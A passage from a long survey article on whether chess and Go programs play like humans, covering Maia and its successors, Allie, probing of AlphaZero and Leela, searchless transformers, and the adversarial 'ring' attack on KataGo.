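Developers can evidently train a program to talk about pins and king safety however it chooses its moves. Such an explanation is likely whether or not the program chooses moves as a human does, so it changes the odds used earlier very little.

A more informative test would be to edit the model's written reasoning before it chooses a move. If someone inserted a false statement that a knight was pinned, and the model then stopped considering moves with that knight, the statement would at least be affecting its choice as it would a person's.

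## Programs trained to play like people: Maia and its successors

Developers usually build chess engines to win games, so any resemblance to a club player is a by-product. Maia, a program from 2020, was instead trained to predict the move that a person of a given rating would play, good or bad. Maia and its successors should therefore be the programs most likely to show a human error pattern. Maia's code and networks are also public, so researchers can look for the cause of its errors and ask whether people err for the same reason.

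### Predicting the human move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, based Maia on the network design of Leela Chess Zero. They trained it on human games from Lichess instead of the self-play used to train Leela, and it doesn't search before each move as Leela does. Maia's network takes the position and the previous 12 plies and gives each legal move a probability, and Maia plays the most probable one. They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between players in that band.

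"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" scores the programs by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the person actually played. The test set for each rating band came from 10,000 new games, excluding the first ten plies, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

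Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves, and the strongest version of Leela matched 46%. Maia matched between 46% and 52.9%, with the lowest score when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. On players rated 1800 to 1899, the version trained on players rated 1700 to 1799 scored 52.7%.

How accuracy changed with players' ratings is more informative than these totals. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested fifteen versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, and every one matched strong players better than weak ones. A 15-ply search predicted weak players better than a 5-ply search. Cutting an engine's depth therefore lowers its rating without making its moves more like those of lower-rated people. Leela's accuracy hardly depended on the player's rating, and one version matched about 40% of moves at 1100, 1500 and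 1900. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate near the rating band it was trained on.

Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, although every program predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. A separate network used the position, the players' ratings and the clock times to predict whether a player was about to blunder. It was right 71.7% of the time in a test where half the moves were blunders.

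### Why no program can score 100%

A score near 53% may look poor, but players of the same level choose different moves in the same position. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, point out that even one player won't always repeat a choice. Let $p(m \mid s)$ be the probability that players at some level choose move $m$ in position $s$. A program that has to name one move does best by naming the most popular, so its accuracy can't exceed

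$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_m \, p(m \mid s)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ stands for the average over positions. If half of all 1800 players choose one move, 30% a second and 20% a third, the best possible score in that position is 50%.

Suppose half of 1800-rated players choose one move in a position, 30% choose a second and 20% choose a third. A program that always picks the most popular move matches a player's choice 50% of the time, while two such players match each other only 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$). Move-matching accuracy measures how well a program predicts a group of players, and a very high score doesn't make the program a typical member of that group.

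The ceiling also depends on how much of the game the program receives as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small network's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4% when it received the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. Earlier moves probably reveal something about the player's plans and weaknesses. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players, because these players' moves are simple but inconsistent.

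### One network for every rating

Because the nine versions of Maia were trained separately, their predictions were inconsistent with one another. In a given position, one version might predict the right move, the next a blunder, and the one after that the right move again. People seldom improve in that way. Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one, Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as input along with the position. They trained it on 169 million games.

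Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of test positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. The gain in accuracy was smaller, with Maia-2 matching an average of 53.3% of moves across three groups of players, compared with 51.4% for the best single version of Maia.

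### Allie and its human opponents

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program meant to think and resign as people do, as well as choose moves like theirs. Allie works like a language model. It receives the two players' ratings, the time limit and the moves so far, and predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would spend on it, and who will win. It treats resignation as one more possible move. It learned from 91 million games of blitz, in which each player usually has three to five minutes.

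Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with those of the human players. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the person had played on. It also tracked the board well from the list of moves. Its top-ranked move was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from random games, but in 96.6% of random positions where the king was in check.

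Zhang and colleagues then put the original Maia and several versions of Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. One version of Allie drew its moves at random according to the network's probabilities. Another added a search, which examined more continuations when the network predicted that a person would think for longer. Maia and the version of Allie without search both played roughly evenly with opponents rated below 2100. So a network can match 1800-rated blitz players without a search program, whereas club players in Gobet's experiment looked about three plies ahead. Against opponents rated above 2400, the version without search scored only 11.1%. Adding search reduced the average gap between Allie's performance and its opponents' ratings from 127 points to 49.

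In a survey after the games, 28.9% of players strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, and 24.8% strongly agreed that Maia was. The players knew they were facing a program, so these answers are weak evidence of whether it could pass for a person. Their comments are more useful. One player rated 1139 said that a beginner might miss a fork but wouldn't give up a queen for nothing. The player said weakened Stockfish does this but Allie didn't seem to. A player rated 2038 reported winning a piece that "seemed to come out of nowhere", with no missed tactic to explain it. Many players complained of blunders late in the game.

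One opponent, rated 1998, noticed that Allie took a few seconds over a rook capture that completed a combination. A person who had planned the combination would have captured immediately. Allie predicts how long people would take and uses that prediction to set both its pauses and its amount of search, whereas a person takes a long time because the position is hard to work out. The trial tested only Allie's moves, timing and resignations, which is not enough to support the claim in Digital Trends' *Blindsided by brutal AI chess bots?* that it "thinks like a human". The same caution applies to Maia, which, according to *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), has no explicit model of the mental steps behind a move.

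### Maia-3 and a comparison from October 2026

Monroe and colleagues' own program is Maia-3, whose network handles each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. They tested it on the 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues had used for Allie:

| Program | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 53.7% |
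| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The language model from the 2023 reports matched human moves better than Maia and Maia-2. Zhang and colleagues gave it a game heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, but it still predicted ordinary players' moves quite well. It may have been trained on much more chess than the other programs, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the result suggests that a language model can learn much of human playing style from text alone.

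Maia-3 seems to share some human concepts too. Monroe and colleagues looked for features in its internal activity and inspected the positions that activated each one most strongly. Many of the features matched familiar ideas, such as a knight pinned by a bishop or a king in danger of checkmate on the back rank. But sharing a concept also requires using it to choose moves, and they didn't show that Maia-3's moves depend on these features.

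More recently, Marcus (2026), who has an interest in the result, tested his own program, Chessbook-1, against Maia-3 and Allie 2.0 in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*. Allie 2.0 is far larger than the Allie of 2024. The test used 28,000 blitz positions from September 2026, later than any of the three programs' training data. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of the players' moves, and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each matched 57.3%, a statistical tie. Maia-2 matched 50%. Stockfish, limited to the rating of the player whose move it had to predict, matched only 24% to 40%.

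For players rated 1800 to 2200, the three leading programs scored between 59% and 60%. These figures are fairly believable because Marcus gains nothing by reporting a tie. The case for Chessbook-1 rests on its playing strength, for which Marcus gives it 81 out of 100 on his own scale, compared with 56 for Maia-3 and 48 for Allie 2.0. Someone else needs to confirm that ranking.

### Good predictions, wrong strength

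A program can predict moves well and still play at the wrong level. Marcus gives the example of a program that puts 95% of its probability on the right move and 5% on bizarre blunders. If it draws its moves from those probabilities, it has the same weakness as an engine that plays an occasional random move. The blunders don't lower its move-matching accuracy, because that measure counts only the program's first choice.

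Always playing the most likely move causes the opposite error. In a given position, 40% of players rated 1100 might find the right move while the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. The right move is still the most popular, so the program plays it every time, even though most of the players it imitates blunder. Over a whole game, such a program may blunder much less than any of them.

Allie matched almost the same share of human moves with search (55.9%) as without it (55.7%), but its playing strength differed widely. Against opponents rated 2500, the version with search performed at 2528 and the version without it at 2136. A few moves in each game decide most results, and those moves have little effect on a match rate averaged over all moves.

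### Does search make a program more human?

When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to the original Maia, its accuracy in predicting people's moves dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though people also calculate when they play. Allie's search improved its predictions only for players rated 2300 or more.

Calculation clearly helps to predict the moves of the very strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. Prediction error fell by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800, and by 22% for those above 3000. The engine's scores helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it, which suggests that the human had calculated. Carlson had no engine scores for players below 2500, so we can't tell from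 these results how much calculation would help to predict an 1800 player's moves.

Club players may still calculate, even though search failed to improve predictions at lower ratings. They overlook things even when calculating three plies ahead, so adding an engine's accurate search results may push a prediction towards moves that the player never found. A better test would add a short search with human-like lapses, similar to the model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to four-in-a-row.

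How closely a program seems to imitate a player also depends on the measure. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tuned Maia-2 to 16 champions of the twentieth century. Adding search then lowered the share of moves that matched the champion's from 45.5% to 26.3%. But they then compared how often each kind of change to the board occurred in the champion's games and in the program's moves, on a scale where 0 means identical. By this measure, search brought the program closer to the champion, from 0.141 to 0.101. They warn that search may simply have smoothed out the differences. A program could also do well on this measure while choosing a different move from the champion's in almost every position.

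### "Playing Dumb"

Maia-2 can play like a beginner or an expert without any change to its parameters. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this to ask whether the network no longer represents threats and pins at a low rating setting, or still represents them but plays a bad move anyway.

They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting, for players rated below 1100, but finds the best move at higher settings. They then listed 172 concepts that a computer can check from the board alone. Most are about whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others concern forks, pins, open files and the safety of the king and queen. In 93.6% of the positions, the move chosen at the higher setting dealt with at least one concept that the move chosen at the lowest setting did not.

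For each concept at each of the 11 rating settings, the researchers trained linear probes like those Karvonen used to read the board from Chess-GPT. Half of the examples contained the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes averaged about 96%, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. A probe trained at the highest setting was still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 evidently stores these facts in nearly the same form whatever playing strength it is set to.

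Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 and found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from the network at higher rating settings. Simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen, were equally readable at every setting. A low setting may therefore make the network represent who stands better less clearly, without affecting how it represents such facts.

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the stored facts were enough for better moves. Maia-2's last step turns a list of 1,024 activations, $z_e$, into a score for each move:

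$$\text{scores} = W z_e + b$$

The rating setting $e$ affects $z_e$, but the last step uses the same weights, $W$ and $b$, for all ratings. The researchers retrained only these weights to produce the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts. In another experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified the internal features most closely associated with a concept. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move in new positions.

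| Rating setting | Unchanged | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying randomly chosen features raised the lowest figure only to 16.3%, so the gain depends on which features are amplified. Training the output layer only on activations from the highest setting still gave 80.0% in the lowest band. The beginner setting therefore keeps most of the information the expert setting uses.

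The jump from 14.4% to 82.8% overstates the effect retraining would have in ordinary games. The starting figure is low because the researchers picked positions in which the lowest setting blunders. They also trained and tested each new output layer on positions where the best move deals with one known concept. A layer trained on positions with a weak piece on e5 could gain a lot just by favouring captures on e5. The retrained layers mostly did worse than the original in positions about other concepts, which fits this explanation. The experiment shows that the network contained the information, but not that a small change would turn the imitation beginner into a good all-round player. The concepts describe only the current position, so the results don't cover planning.

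### The same mistake for a different reason

Suppose that Maia-2, set to 1100, leaves a knight where the opponent can take it, as many 1100 players would. The threat is usually present in its activations, but the rating setting keeps it from deciding the move. It would therefore usually be wrong to conclude that Maia-2 had missed the threat, though a teacher would probably conclude this about a pupil who made the same move. A program can reproduce an 1100 player's errors without sharing that player's state of knowledge.

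The same is probably true of an imitation 1800 player, though the evidence is weaker. The probes were as accurate at the 1800 setting as at the others, but there was little for retraining to correct because Maia-2 already found the best move in about nine out of ten of these positions.

People also fail to use what they know. Club players sometimes lose a piece to a threat they would have pointed out at once if asked. The four-in-a-row players mentioned earlier improved largely by overlooking less. If weak chess players mostly fail in this way, Maia-2's blunders are more human than they seem. But Chase and Simon's recall experiment suggests that weaker players sometimes lack the information altogether. Jiao and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show which kind of failure is more common among weak players.

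An experiment with people could test this. Researchers would choose positions in which 1100 players often make the blunder that Maia-2 predicts, and show them to players rated 1100 and 1800. Each player would pick a move at blitz speed. The board would then disappear, so that players couldn't use it to work out answers after hearing the questions. They would be asked about the kinds of facts the probes tested for, such as whether the knight on f6 had more attackers than defenders. Weaker players also remember positions less well, so some questions should test memory of facts unrelated to the blunder.

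Maia-2's blunders would resemble human ones if players who had just blundered knew about the threat nearly as often as those who had avoided it. If most of them did not know the knight was in danger, Maia-2 would be reproducing their moves despite encoding the threat they had missed. A hint, the human counterpart of amplifying a feature, could provide a second check. If told only to look at the knight, an 1100 player who had known about the threat but neglected it should find the right move about as often as an 1800 player does.

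## Very strong networks: human concepts, strange moves and blind spots

A strange move by a club player is usually a sign that the player doesn't understand chess. Programs rated far above 1800 are a good test of whether this is also true of other players, because some win with moves that few teachers would recommend, while others fail in positions that a club player would find easy.

### AlphaZero and its strange moves

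DeepMind's AlphaZero, first described in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the game's result. The search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. The program repeated these steps 800 times before each move in the training run described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021).

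Training then pulls the network towards the results of the search. If $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$, the training procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) + \text{(error in predicting the result)}$$

plus a term that discourages very large weights. The sum is smallest when the network's probabilities match the shares. Because the search looks further ahead than the network can alone, its choices are usually better, so the network learns from a slightly stronger version of itself. The improved network makes the next search stronger still, and so on for a million training steps.

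This procedure does not reward moves for looking sensible to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in that Black's pawn is on h6.

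A few moves later in the same line, White lets Black take the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White would be losing without the pawn on h6, but the pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to stand better. The first odd move therefore makes the second one work, though a club player watching the game might conclude that White had wasted a move and then lost a queen.

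### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network represents human chess concepts. They took the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety, mobility and threats, and added 116 more specific concepts, including forks, pins and contested files. For each concept they trained a linear probe at every layer and at many stages of training. They penalized the weights so that each probe relied on a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. For numerical concepts, they scored the probes by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. They also trained probes on the raw board to see how much the network had added.

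Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from the board. The $r^2$ for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position rose above 0.75 after ten layers. Many concepts began to get easier to read at around 32,000 training steps, about when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material. King safety and mobility became important much later.

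McGrath and colleagues also examined the probe's worst errors, the positions where its overall evaluation differed most from Stockfish's. The probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did in 12 of these, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to take the capture into account. This difference in how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search may lead them to represent positions differently.

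McGrath and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these concepts to choose its moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer, earlier version of the grandmaster study, offers some evidence that it does. When the researchers amplified the activations that correspond to human strategic concepts, AlphaZero solved more puzzles.

These concepts are in the network, which plays much worse alone than the full program does. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had a 2020 version of AlphaZero's network choose moves from its move probabilities alone, without search. It was rated 1777 in their tournament of programs, compared with 2470 when it used a search of 400 simulations. A network that learned without human games can therefore play at about 1800 on that scale, and it probably shares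 many concepts with people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with positions in which its search clearly preferred one line of play to another. They then looked for the simplest direction in the network's activations that separates the two lines:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every move } t$$

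Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after move $t$ of the better and worse lines, respectively. The vector $v$ represents a candidate concept that is more present in the better line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps most of the entries at zero.

Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. The researchers first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of each concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't account for those concepts better than human games did.

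Four of the world's best grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

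| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the 13 concepts count equally, whole-number gains and losses in this pattern give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

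What the grandmasters learned is less certain. The study had no control group that looked at unrelated AlphaZero games, so the participants may simply have learned to expect odd moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They also suggest that human players learn which ideas suit which kinds of position, and so overlook ideas that break the usual rules. One grandmaster called a move useful but the plan behind it "not natural".

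If the gain is real, AlphaZero's strangest moves are based partly on ideas that people can learn from a few examples. The moves looked alien because the grandmasters hadn't seen these ideas in such positions.

### Looking ahead without a search

Club players near 1800 look a little over three plies ahead. A network that chooses a move in a single pass has no search program, but it may have learned to look ahead in a similar way within that pass. McGrath and colleagues could read from AlphaZero's network whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead.

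Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found stronger evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero. They used tactical puzzles with one clear solution several moves long, and replaced the network's activations for one square at a time with activations from a different version of the position. Suppose the solution is a rook check followed by a capture on f7. If the network chooses the check because of the later capture, changing its activations for f7 should make the check less likely. Replacing the activations for squares where later moves would land did have unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move. Disabling parts of the network that pass information between squares gave further evidence of look-ahead.

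Jenner and colleagues couldn't describe the procedure the network follows, and they studied only one line of play in each position. They also chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves. Its look-ahead varied greatly from position to position.

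*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network favours the right move at an earlier layer but ultimately chooses another. The researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and concluded that the network still looks ahead, but that learned preferences for certain kinds of move override the look-ahead. Similarly, at its beginner setting, Maia-2 represents a threat and then plays a move that ignores it.

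So Leela's process is like a person's in that a later move can influence the choice of the first, but it is otherwise quite different. A person follows one line and then another over seconds or minutes, and spends longer on difficult positions, while a single pass through the network takes the same number of steps in every position.

### A transformer that seems to turn "alien"

Ruoss and colleagues trained the searchless network mentioned at the start, which was rated 2895 on Lichess against people and 2299 against opponents that were nearly all programs. It is a 270-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network that language models use. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, taking a twentieth of a second for each move. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and in a game it plays the move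 with the highest prediction. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it hadn't memorised the answers.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed this transformer for six human concepts. Their positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection that experts had labelled by theme. They also collected 240 new positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game so that players can't rely on memorised openings. They trained three kinds of probe on ordinary positions and tested them on both sets. The most accurate kind gave these results:

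| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Accuracy was highest in the early layers and usually fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network begins with human-like representations and shifts towards "alien" ones as it gets closer to choosing a move. They also report a drop of 10 to 20% on the shuffled positions, which they take as evidence that the network memorised patterns.

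Their own results show a smaller drop. Across the six concepts and three kinds of probe, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. Only 4 of the 18 drops reached 10 points. Some of this loss may come from the probes. A probe trained on ordinary positions can rely on regularities that shuffled positions lack, and so fail on shuffled positions even if the network represents the concept equally well in both.

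The fall in the deeper layers is larger, but it isn't good evidence that the network thinks unlike a human. The transformer estimates the winning chances after one particular move, and two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations from which it produces that estimate. By the last few layers, those activations need to contain little more than the estimate itself. Similarly, a person who has considered a knight outpost and decided to play the knight to d5 may be thinking only of the move while reaching for the piece.

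McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in AlphaZero. They could decode threats and material balance most accurately from an early layer, and much less accurately from later ones. They suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Neither explanation means the network failed to use these concepts.

High accuracy in the early layers is also weak evidence of human-like thought. Those layers are close to the raw board, and a simple formula applied directly to the board might detect a central pawn advance quite well. Karvonen's probes of an untrained network identified about 75% of squares correctly. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network or the raw board, so we can't tell how much of the 85% accuracy comes from what the network learned.

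Results from AlphaZero's late layers also count against a general drift away from human ideas. The 2023 version of Schut and colleagues' paper used the same Strategic Test Suite and found that, in those layers, the directions for the suite's concepts held for 90 to 92% of new test data. This score differs from Lomasov and colleagues' accuracy measure, and the networks differ too, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the result shows that human strategic concepts can still be readable late in a strong network's computation.

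The transformer's results in actual Chess960 games give a better reason to suspect that it relies on familiar patterns. Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller version with 9 million parameters, which was rated 2054 at ordinary blitz and only 1539 at Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so part of the 515-point gap may come from the different rating scales. The Chess960 opponents were programs, and a program that searches loses little when the starting position changes. Human players, by contrast, would all lose their opening knowledge, so their ratings relative to one another might hardly change even if everyone played worse.

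### How to fail to win a won game

The large transformer sometimes made aimless moves in positions it had already won. Ruoss and colleagues divided winning chances into 128 equal bands, with the top band covering about 99.2% to 100%, and counted every forced checkmate as 100%. The network therefore rates a checkmate in three moves the same as a checkmate in fifteen. In one game, the small version could give checkmate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another, and it played the slower one.

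The network receives only the current position, so it may start one winning plan, switch to another and then switch back. For the same reason, it can't detect that a position has already occurred twice, and it may allow a draw by repetition. The developers added two corrections. One treats a move that would repeat the position for the third time as a draw. The other lets Stockfish choose among the best moves when both the network and Stockfish give all of the top five winning chances above 99%. The published ratings therefore include a little help from a conventional engine.

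The transformer can shuffle a rook back and forth when an easy checkmate is available because it correctly rates each of these moves as winning, its training didn't favor quick wins, and its input contains no record of its previous moves. If a club player did the same, we would conclude that the player didn't know how to force the checkmate, but that would be the wrong explanation for the transformer.

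Its tactical blunders are more serious. The masters who reviewed its games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical mistake. In another game, playing Black, it gave up a rook for a knight on b4 and evaluated its position as better, while Stockfish's evaluation favored White. One move later, the transformer's evaluation also favored White. A player who looked one move further would have noticed the problem in time.

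The rating of 2895 also comes from blitz. A commenter on *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* pointed out that a player without search gains nothing from extra time. People play better with more time, so the transformer would probably have a lower rating against them in slow games.

### The ring in Go

A striking example of a blind spot in a strong program comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns largely from self-play, as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any person.

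Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all its stones at once. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made up to 10 million visits to positions before each move. More search may help so little because the network directs it. If the network rates the ring as very safe, the search will probably spend little time on the moves that capture it.

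One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs. This creates a loop like those in the chess results described earlier. Top professionals lose to KataGo, KataGo loses to the expert, and the expert would presumably lose to the top professionals.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports tests of the updated program. An attacker retrained against the December 2023 version won 65% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developers added positions from that attack too, but another attacker, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, then won 56% of its games against a 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. The extra training helped but did not remove the weakness, since both win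 rates are lower than the original attack achieved before KataGo was trained on such positions.

Human players find these positions easy because anyone who has learned the capture rule can count the empty points next to a group, whatever its shape. KataGo must have learned something that gives the right answer for nearly every group in normal games but the wrong one for large rings. In this case the failure is good evidence that the program lacks the general concept, though its ordinary games gave hardly any sign of this.

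### Fortresses in chess

In chess, a "fortress" is a position in which one side has much less material but the other side can't make progress. In a simple example, White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file against a lone black king on h8. The pawn needs to reach h8 to become a queen, but h8 is a dark square, so the bishop can never control it. White can't drive the king out of the corner, and if the attempt leaves Black with no legal move, the game is a draw by stalemate.

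A program that only counts material gives White +400 here, for a bishop and a pawn. Searching a few plies deeper doesn't help, because White can keep both pieces indefinitely. This is another example of the horizon effect, because the program would have to search about 100 plies ahead to reach the draw under the 50-move rule, which applies after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

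Real engines handle this example with a special rule or an endgame tablebase. Larger fortresses, often built around pawns that block each other, can contain too many pieces for any tablebase. An engine may then report a large advantage for dozens of moves while its pieces go back and forth. A person who sees that nothing can break through doesn't need to calculate further. A network such as AlphaZero's has a better chance of recognizing the draw than a material count does, because it learns to predict results, but only if similar positions came up often enough in its training games.

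Misjudging a fortress rarely changes an engine's result. If the engine is the stronger side and no win exists, it gets the same draw it would have got with a correct evaluation. It loses half a point only when it had a real win and mistakenly exchanged pieces into a fortress. An opponent who knew of the weakness could aim for such exchanges, but they would still be difficult to achieve against a strong engine.

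### Why a high rating can hide a large error

Suppose that position $s$ comes up on average $d(s)$ times per game, and that a program's misjudgement of it costs $c(s)$ points each time. The average cost per game is

$$C = \sum_s d(s)\, c(s)$$

A very large error adds almost nothing to this sum if the position is rare enough. If a blind spot turns an even game into a loss once in every 1,000 games, the program's average score against equal opponents falls from 0.5 to 0.4995. That lowers its rating by about a third of a point, which is too little to detect in a rating list.

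An opponent who knows about the blind spot can make it come up more often. If the opponent reaches the position in nine games out of ten, wins all of those and loses the rest, the expected-score formula puts the opponent about 380 points above the program, even though the program plays exactly as it did before. Balogh and Jelasity's adversary exploited small chess networks in a similar way, by steering games towards illegal moves.

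Self-play training has a similar weakness. It reduces the average error over the positions that the program reaches against itself, so positions that neither side creates have almost no effect on what the network learns. Errors in those positions therefore remain, and games against programs that play similarly don't reveal them. To find them, testers have to choose positions deliberately, for instance by training an opponent to exploit them or by checking that the network evaluates a mirrored board the same way.

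People also have blind spots that opponents can exploit. Opening traps work because a natural-looking move loses, and strong players learn which traps their opponents are likely to fall into. In a few of the endgame positions Anderson and colleagues studied, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Even the four grandmasters found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before their lesson.

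A person's rating hides such gaps for the same reason a program's does, but the gaps are in different places. A Go player can easily save a ring of stones that KataGo fails to save, whereas a world champion may miss a bishop move because it seems to waste time. People can also close some gaps faster. The grandmasters improved after about four examples of each idea, while KataGo still lost most of its games to a slightly different ring after two rounds of extra training.

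## Telling people from machines: cheating detection, blind trials and consistency checks

A phone can now beat any human chess player, so tournament organisers have a practical reason to tell human moves from engine moves. Kenneth Regan, whose rating estimate for Chess 4.7 appeared earlier, advises FIDE on suspected cheating. In *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026), he traces this work to the 2006 world championship match, when Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of playing an engine's moves.

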